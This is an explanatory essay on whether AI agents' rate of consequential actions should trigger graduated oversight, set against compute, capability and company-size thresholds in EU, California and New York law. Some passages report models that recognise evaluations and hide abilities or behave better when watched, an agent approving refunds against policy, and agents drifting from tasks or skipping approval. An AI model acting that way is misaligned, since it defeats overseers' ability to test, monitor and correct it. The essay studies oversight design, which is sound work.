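# Action rate and throughput as triggers for graduated oversight of AI agents

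## What is an action-rate trigger?

An action-rate trigger is a rule that places an AI agent under closer oversight once it takes more than a set number of consequential actions in a given period. The agent might be software that pays invoices, answers customers or changes files on a server. Closer oversight might range from keeping fuller records to having a person approve each payment before it goes out. Today's rules for advanced AI are mostly based on the computing power used to train a model, its abilities in tests, or the size of the company that built it. A developer can know all of these before customers use the product, but an action rate exists only once an agent is at work. The same model can have a rate of zero in one business and thousands an hour in another.

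### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools, with little or no human direction between actions. A tool is any software that the system can call on, such as a search engine, a payment service or a program that edits files. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science alone, and most of them rest on ideas such as autonomy that are hard to observe from outside. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses a more practical definition, under which an agent is any AI system with tools that let it act. Tool use is a natural starting point for a rule about rates because it leaves records.

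An agent runs in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and starting again. The model, here a large language model, produces text, including any requests to use tools. The harness, ordinary software around the model, carries out each request and returns the result to the model as new input. For example, the model can issue a refund only if the harness passes its request to a payment system.

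Suppose a customer tells a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked. The model generates a short plan and a request for the order record, which the harness fetches. The model then requests the returns policy, compares it with the order and requests a refund, which the harness sends to the payment system. Once the refund goes through, the agent replies to the customer. The run might involve several pages of generated text and half a dozen tool calls, but only the refund and the reply change anything outside the agent.

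A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Planning, generating text and reading are internal steps, however many the agent takes. Agent developers already draw roughly this distinction. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates "data" tools, which retrieve information, from "action" tools, which update records or send messages. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system that, in difficult cases, runs an extra check just before each "backend write", a change to a firm's records such as a refund or cancellation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop, with seven tools that write to its database and eight that do not. Its grading compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that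 should have resulted, so looking up an order repeatedly does not affect the comparison.

An agent can make many tool calls while taking few consequential actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes high volumes of sums unsupervised. If the results change nothing outside the agent, its action rate is zero. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is an estimate by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which classified each call from its context. The share of consequential calls must be higher, because some consequential actions, such as changing a file, can be reversed. A threshold of 100 an hour would still be much stricter if it counted tool calls than if it counted consequential actions. Consequential actions are harder to count, partly because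 the labels on tools can't always be trusted. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, provides labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" but warns that they may be false.

### The refund agent and its speed

In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent normally issues 40 refunds an hour, averaging 60 dollars each. During a fault, it issues 2,000 an hour. These figures cover only refunds, although the agent's messages to customers are also consequential actions. A retry loop could plausibly cause the jump. The payment system pays the customer but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent's records show a failed refund and the agent tries again, in hundreds of conversations at once. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, published an IBM vice-president's account of a real customer-service agent that approved refunds against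 company policy.

An agent's action rate is the number of consequential actions it takes per unit time. The refund agent normally issues one refund every 90 seconds; during the fault it issues one every 1.8 seconds. Throughput is the total number of consequential actions per unit time across all of one operator's agents. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. Throughput can be high even when each agent's action rate is normal. If the retailer ran fifty refund agents, each at the normal 40 refunds an hour, its throughput would be 2,000 refunds an hour, the same as from one faulty agent.

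An agent that takes n consequential actions in a period of length W has a rate of n / W, and an operator's throughput is the sum of its agents' rates over the same period. W is the averaging window, and its length affects how clearly a short burst shows up. If the fault lasts three minutes, the agent might issue 100 refunds in that time instead of the usual two. A one-minute window inside the fault gives about 33 refunds, fifty times the usual figure. A one-hour window around the whole burst gives 138, about three and a half times the usual 40. A 24-hour window gives 1,058 instead of 960, an average of 44 an hour, which is easy to mistake for a slightly busy day.

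A trigger at 100 refunds an hour would catch this burst with either of the shorter windows but miss it with the longest. The one-minute window would also cause false alarms, because two ordinary refunds in the same minute amount to a rate of 120 an hour. If refunds fall at random times, about one minute in seven will contain two or more. Companies that limit traffic often use several windows together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists OpenAI limits on requests per minute and per day, and a customer who exceeds either one gets an error. Those limits apply to requests for the model's output, which may not lead to any action.

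### Adding oversight and stopping the agent

An oversight tier is one of several levels of duty. A light tier might require only logs of the agent's actions, while heavier ones might add live monitoring by staff, human approval before each action, or registration with a regulator. Developers already use most of these measures. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes approval before an action, review afterwards, and letting the agent run alone until a risk signal halts it for human input. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead divides oversight by timing into retrospective, real-time and continuous. Developers now choose among these largely as a matter of product design. A tiered system would make particular forms of oversight mandatory, so it would need a way to determine when each requirement begins.

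A trigger is a measured value that moves an agent or operator into a higher tier of oversight. A cap blocks or delays actions above a set rate, whatever the tier. Suppose a fault makes a retailer's agent attempt 2,000 refunds an hour. With a cap of 200 an hour, the agent issues 200 refunds in the first hour and the rest wait or fail. If 200 an hour is only a trigger, the agent continues at 2,000 an hour while the higher tier's new duty takes effect, and the outcome depends on that duty. If the duty is logging, the refunds continue, but the retailer has a better record of them afterwards. If it is live monitoring, a person can see the surge and shut the agent down.

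Requiring human approval also slows the agent, so it acts partly as a rate limit. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how a developer can require approval for a tool, such as one that cancels orders. The run pauses before the tool executes and resumes once somebody approves or rejects the request. A reviewer who needs a minute for each refund can clear 60 an hour, so this tier would hold the refund agent well below the 200-an-hour cap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding only the steps that depend on the pending decision and letting the others continue. The refund agent could then keep doing lookups, but each refund would still wait for approval.

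Triggers and caps also work together. *SPOQ* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating teams of coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of a limit, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100% to protect against agents that run up costs by retrying failed tasks. The throttling and the halt are caps, while the warning is close to a trigger if someone has a duty to respond to it.

### Rate, time unchecked and track record

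Actions per unit time, actions since a human last checked and total actions ever taken are easy to confuse, and a threshold that suits one of them will trigger at the wrong time if applied to another. Suppose the retailer launched its refund agent a year ago, a supervisor looks through the refunds at nine each morning, and the fault begins at noon. By half past twelve, the agent's action rate has been fifty times normal for half an hour. The agent has taken 1,120 actions since the last check, eight times the usual 140. Its lifetime total has risen by less than a third of one per cent, from about 350,000 to about 351,000.

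The number of actions since the last check shows how far an agent can get before anyone looks, and much of the published data on agents uses this kind of count. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, found that each human prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. Anthropic (2025) reported that, among its own staff, the number of actions the agent took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Anthropic's counts include internal steps such as reading files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before intervention. These figures don't give a rate, because ten actions may take ten seconds or a whole day. OpenAI's advice to bring in a person once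 an agent exceeds a limit on retries or actions also doesn't specify a time period.

Rate and checking affect each other. If the retailer required a human check after every ten refunds, the supervisor would have 15 minutes between checks on a normal day and 18 seconds during the fault. The length of time an agent works alone is a poor guide to its action rate or to how often it is checked. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and noted that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. An agent that doubled its action rate could therefore look less autonomous if judged by how long it works alone.

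Total actions matter mainly as a track record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. A refund agent that has issued 350,000 correct refunds has a case for lighter oversight that a new agent lacks. A large total can therefore support loosening oversight even while a high rate supports tightening it. The total should also be considered alongside some evidence of quality, since the faulty agent, left running, would issue a year's worth of refunds in just over a week.

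### Replace, add or leave out

Lawmakers could use action rates to oversee agents in three ways. The most radical is to replace existing thresholds with them. A compute threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model, and a capability threshold depends on what the model can do in tests. If action rates replaced both, neither would affect how closely an agent is overseen. The refund agent might run on a small, cheap model and still reach the top tier at 2,000 refunds an hour, while an agent built on the most powerful model available would stay in the bottom tier if it took two actions a day.

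A second option is to add action rates to those thresholds and to entity thresholds, which depend on a feature of the company such as its revenue. Training compute and test results could still determine what a developer must do before release, and the action rate could determine what an operator must do while the agent runs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give some support to looking at agents in operation, arguing in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents fit this assumption badly. Their argument does not single out speed, however, so a regulator who accepted it might prefer another measure of an agent in use, such as how much money it can move.

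Lawmakers could also leave action rates out of the law. The retailer could still count refunds, alert its staff and cap the agent to limit its losses, but the count would have no legal effect. Anthropic urges similar restraint, since it considers it too early to mandate particular forms of oversight. It expects that requiring humans to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of that friction, though its data do show that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Its objection is a reason not to make approval of every action an oversight tier, but it leaves open whether a high rate should trigger a lighter duty such as live monitoring.

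## What decides today how closely an AI system is overseen?

The main laws on advanced AI are the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. They place their duties for the most powerful models on developers, and identify those models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Some duties also depend on a company's revenue. If a retailer's refund agent sped up from 40 refunds an hour to 2,000, these laws would not move it into a higher oversight tier. Developers' own safety policies add thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

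### Counting the operations in training

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A compute threshold applies to the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The Californian and New York thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26.

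The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, called "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the Act presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a model in this class must test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties do not depend on how many actions agents built on the model take per day.

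California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The count includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

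The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended act also has a threshold of 10^26. It requires a transparency report much like California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

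The best case for compute is that a developer can know the figure early, count it simply and prove it to outsiders. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on each point. A chip that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach 10^26 operations, so a developer might reserve 25,000 such chips for 116 days. It would have to plan this months ahead, and the chip supplier, the data centre and the power company would all have records that could expose a falsely low figure.

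An action rate scores poorly on the first of these points because it can't be measured until an agent is at work. This matters most for duties that must be done before release, such as testing whether a model can help make weapons, and much less for those that begin only after launch, such as live monitoring.

### Why training compute is losing its value as a signal

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) summarises his explanation in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*: better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so the size of a training run is now a much weaker guide to how capable the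 model will be. Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

Anthropic's statement is strong evidence against the 10^26 threshold, because the company knows its own training runs, but it doesn't show that every leading model is below the threshold. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. According to the same discussion, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not reach a low number by leaving out the later stages of training.

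In California, a developer that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for models above that threshold. A new Claude model trained below the threshold could therefore be among the most capable in the world and still not require a report. The law would not apply to a developer that had never trained a model above the threshold.

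The commenter on LessWrong guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 improved models about as much as tripling the compute would. If that is right, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that previously took 3 × 10^26. OpenAI's releases suggest another reason why the size of training runs has become a less reliable measure of progress. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of growth, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute than its predecessor.

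An obvious response is to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which Anthropic has called for since June 2026, as 机器之心 reports, and used in a draft federal bill. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs that big laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument and an estimate that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, suggests that gap is too large for at least some leading models. His concern about cost remains, since a small company may also train a less capable model with more than 10^25 operations.

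A lower threshold would also need further updates. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when advances in algorithms or hardware make this necessary, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

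Some researchers would measure the result of training instead of its size. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues that it makes a poor limit on its own. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. California's rule avoids part of this problem by counting the operations used in reinforcement learning, but that count doesn't measure how well a developer used them.

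### Computation after training

An operator can also make a model more capable, without increasing the number of operations used in its training, by using more computation when running it. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test shows which attempts work. With twenty independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Another way is to have the model generate a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

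Running many copies has a similar effect. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If 10,000 agents using that model each generated a million tokens a day, they would use about 7 × 10^23 operations in a year. That is about a twelfth of the 9 × 10^24 operations used in training. None of it would count towards a threshold on training compute, so a regulator who knew only the model's training compute could not tell whether it was running one refund agent or 10,000.

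Counting computation at the time of use would solve only part of this problem. One agent might generate a million tokens to decide on a single refund, while another might decide on a thousand refunds with the same number of tokens. Their computation counts would be equal despite the difference in consequential actions. An action rate would distinguish them, but it wouldn't capture the first agent's extra reasoning per decision, which might matter if the task were planning a cyberattack.

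### Capability thresholds and the problem of testing

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability in advance and the safeguards it would require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use a biological or chemical weapon. An evaluator might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the groups' success rates. If the model makes a large enough difference, the developer must add protections before releasing it.

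The best argument for this approach is that it tests for the danger directly. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what it can do, such as give expert help with weapons, and not on its size. The AI Act likewise makes capability the legal test and uses compute only as grounds for presuming it. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. The law therefore requires developers to publish and follow their frameworks but gives them considerable freedom over what the frameworks contain.

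Anthropic's framework of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Progress in AI capabilities must be running, or look set to run, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold measures the speed of technical progress, so a laboratory could cross it even if its agents take few consequential actions.

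Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator METR, thinks it already has. Her evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took months of work with unusual access to the company. But METR acknowledged that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. An outsider can't easily settle the disagreement. By comparison, a retailer and its auditor could look at the same payment log and agree fairly quickly on how many refunds an agent had issued.

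Tests also have to be updated as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A test that every new model passes can't show which of them is most dangerous. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the model might have passed with better tools or instructions.

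A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. It might hide an ability by performing badly, or avoid behaviour that it would show in ordinary use. This makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's recent audits of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. 机器之心 reports that scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for awareness of being under evaluation, so it may be better behaved or just better at noticing an audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

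Capability tests have the same weakness as these audits of how models behave. An action rate doesn't depend on a staged test. It records what an agent has done to real accounts and files, including anything it did because it believed nobody was checking. But it doesn't reveal abilities the agent hasn't used yet, and for the gravest risks a regulator would want to know about an ability before the agent uses it.

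### Entity thresholds and the size of the company

California's SB 53 imposes some duties only on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and include summaries of their risk assessments in their transparency reports. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

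Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's March amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with one based on revenue, which reduced the number of developers with additional duties. The definition of a frontier model still depends on compute. A company with billions in revenue but no model trained with more than 10^26 operations is not a large frontier developer in New York or California, so a revenue threshold of this kind doesn't capture relevant models that the compute threshold misses.

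Legislators who favour entity thresholds are mainly concerned about cost. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Writing and maintaining a safety framework takes specialist staff, whom a company with 500 million dollars in revenue can afford more easily than a start-up can, so a revenue threshold partly answers Sacks's objection. Revenue is also easy to establish from company accounts, and the rule that combines affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a large company to avoid the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary.

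A second argument for looking at the whole company is that some risks arise before any model is released. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4. The company was already using the stronger model internally. A duty that begins when a model is released comes too late to cover such use, but a duty on the company can cover it. SB 53's rule on internal risk assessments is an example, although it too applies only to models above the compute threshold.

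Entity thresholds exempt small companies, which can also cause serious harm. The legislature conceded that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors raised the threshold from 100 million to 500 million dollars to address opponents' concerns, so the figure is not an estimate of where danger begins. The sponsors also narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold.

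For AI agents, the larger problem may be that these laws apply to the wrong company. A retailer with ten billion dollars in revenue can run thousands of refund agents without training a model. As the operator, it decides how many agents to run, what they can spend and who watches them, but the frontier laws of California and New York give it no duties in that role. Lawmakers could write an entity threshold for operators, but revenue would be a poor measure of agent activity, since a large retailer might run no agents and a company of five people might run thousands.

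### Which rules already count use or activity?

Annex XIII of the AI Act is the closest AI law comes to measuring activity. It lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to class a model as a systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption. The criteria, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use and its number of registered end-users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Other criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute.

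None of these criteria is an action rate. Autonomy and scalability are listed as factors in evaluating a model's capabilities, but with no number attached, and access to a payment tool doesn't show how often an agent makes payments. The figure of 10,000 business users measures reach, not activity. If 10,000 businesses each used a model to run one agent that took two consequential actions a day, the agents would take 20,000 actions a day in total. If a single business used another model to run fifty agents, each issuing 2,000 refunds an hour around the clock, they would issue 2.4 million refunds a day. Only the first model would meet the presumption about reach.

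The European Commission could perhaps add a measure of activity, since it says it may introduce additional thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, has already published a study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). But a rate would fit awkwardly into Article 51. Under Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk, although they may take account of the number of users. A high rate of refunds predicts neither very well, since a small, cheap model can issue them. Designation would also place the new duties on the model's developer, even though the retailer chose the rate.

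The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that require human oversight. The Act classifies these systems by their purpose, regardless of how many decisions they make, so a hiring system that ranks ten applicants a week is in the same class as one that ranks ten thousand.

In the United States, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 also sets its threshold by training compute. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Federal work on standards for agents, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation organised into an initiative in February 2026, has focused on security, identity and the ability of different agents to work together. The initiative's standards are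 voluntary, so they don't create a legal trigger.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary too. It comes closer to overseeing individual actions because it recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data. Whether an action needs approval depends on what it would do and whether it could be reversed, so the refund agent's first refund of the day might need approval as much as its two-thousandth. Financial markets do have rules that count events per second, but those rules apply to trading firms and their orders.

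Anthropic has proposed that developers publish information about their agents' actions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures, including how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. This measures the oversight a developer already has, while a rate trigger would help determine how much it needs. A regulator could use the two together. If an agent's action rate rose tenfold while the share of its actions under review fell, the regulator would have good reason to look more closely.

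## Why might faster action call for closer oversight?

When an agent acts faster, people have less time to notice a fault, errors have more chances to occur, and reviewers can check a smaller share of the work. Each is a reason to oversee a fast agent more closely, whatever model it runs on, but they don't all support the same rule. They concern harm that builds up over many actions, but a single transfer or deletion can do great damage at any speed.

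### Harm before the agent stops

The stopping delay is the time between the start of a fault and the moment the agent halts. If an agent takes r consequential actions an hour, the stopping delay is D hours and each faulty action costs h dollars, the harm before the halt is roughly:

H = r × D × h

Suppose the retailer needs 30 minutes to stop its refund agent, and every refund in that time is wrong. At the normal rate of 40 an hour, the agent issues 20 refunds of $60 each, so the retailer loses $1,200. At 2,000 an hour, the agent issues 1,000 refunds and the retailer loses $60,000.

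By the same formula, the retailer would have to stop the agent within 36 seconds to keep the loss in the fast case to 1,200 dollars. A higher oversight tier helps only if it shortens the delay. Live monitoring that cut the delay to five minutes would reduce the loss from 60,000 dollars to 10,000.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, divides an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. It adds that automated limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause. A rule that halted the refund agent after 50 refunds in five minutes would stop it 90 seconds into the fault, at a cost of 3,000 dollars, and staff could investigate afterwards. The first argument therefore supports an automatic halt at least as strongly as it supports closer human oversight.

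Agents sometimes act too fast for people to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, found that people had no timely chance to stop the action in 60 of 695 cases. In some of these, the agent finished before anyone could reasonably react, but in others it never paused for approval. Speed therefore accounts for less than 9% of the 695 cases. A slower agent can also escape notice. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, describes an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a halt. A rate trigger would miss that drift if the assistant kept to its usual pace.

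### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The software followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, but the case shows how much damage a simple error can do when it repeats at high speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the fault in detail.

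Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held the code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature, so orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete, but the router never received that information, much as the refund agent never receives confirmation of its payments.

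In about 45 minutes, the router turned these 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged about $115 a trade and $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

Knight had warnings well before then. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display that limit or raise alerts, and it lagged when volumes were high. Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading, then removed the new software from the seven servers that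 had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". People at Knight noticed the problem quickly, so most of the stopping delay was spent understanding it and deciding what to do. The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, which probably made the unwanted positions more expensive to unwind. Harm per action can therefore rise with the rate, and when it does, the simple formula underestimates the benefit of stopping early.

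A rate trigger alone might not have saved Knight. The router handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares on ordinary days, so it would probably have been in the highest tier already, and staff were watching its positions. The SEC criticised the lack of automatic controls, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have made it obvious that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

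### More actions, more chances of an error

A fast agent can also cause more trouble when nothing unusual has happened to it. Suppose each refund has a small chance p of a serious error, such as two extra zeros in the amount. The chance that one refund avoids the error is 1 − p. If errors are independent, the chance that N refunds all avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one serious error is:

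1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, an agent issuing 40 refunds an hour for eight hours takes 320 actions and has about a 3% chance of making at least one such error. At 2,000 an hour, it takes 16,000 actions and the chance is about 80%. The higher rate need not be a fault, since fifty agents each issuing 40 refunds an hour would also reach it.

The formula includes the number of actions but not their speed. One agent processing 40 refunds an hour would also reach 16,000 after 50 eight-hour days, with the same 80% chance of an error. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to longer tasks: an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The days measure how long the tasks would take a human, so working faster doesn't improve an agent's chance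 of success. Rate matters because people check agents at set intervals. At the normal rate of 40 refunds an hour, the retailer can expect a serious error every 250 hours of work, and a supervisor who reviews the refunds each day would rarely have more than one to find. At 2,000 an hour, the retailer can expect a serious error every five hours on average.

Errors are often correlated, meaning that one makes others more likely. Suppose the agent handles refunds in batches of 100 and interprets the returns policy once for each batch, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it badly wrong. Handling 16,000 refunds a day then takes 160 interpretations, so the chance of any error that day is 1.6%, compared with 80% if each refund could go wrong independently. But each error affects 100 refunds. The average is 1.6 wrong refunds a day in both cases, but correlation produces long periods without errors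 and occasional large losses. This makes a clean record of 16,000 refunds much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

The retry loop in the refund example is an extreme case of correlation. Ordinary software often attaches a key to a payment request so the payment system can recognise a repeat and pay only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that an agent generates each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original and the key may not match. The study also used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An early mistake can therefore affect many later actions, even when the agents have the information needed to correct it.

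Tests of agents suggest that the formula that assumes independent failures often overstates the chance of at least one failure. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents using computers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of individual checks. It passed every check in 28.7% of tasks, about twice the 13.8% expected if failures were independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of requests to online services, found a larger gap. GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time, which implies about a 35% chance of completing twenty in a row, but it completed twenty in a row 72.7% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the grading does not repeat every intermediate check in a long chain. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption but says the evidence suggests that runs either go well or go badly off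 course.

Correlated errors can also weaken a safeguard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If one wrong judgement is enough to spoil the result, independent errors spoil it 36% of the time and fully shared errors only 20%. If both judgements must be wrong to spoil the result, independent errors spoil it 4% of the time and fully shared errors 20%. The second case applies when a second AI system checks a refund agent's work, because a bad refund gets through only if both make a mistake.

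Beaumaster and Schrater also measured how often three copies of a model all misread the same teammate in cooperative tasks. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the error rate of a single copy from 32% to 11%, but the chance that all three were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong 3.4% and 0.15% of the time, respectively. An operator that adds more copies of an agent to check one another may therefore gain much less protection than it expects.

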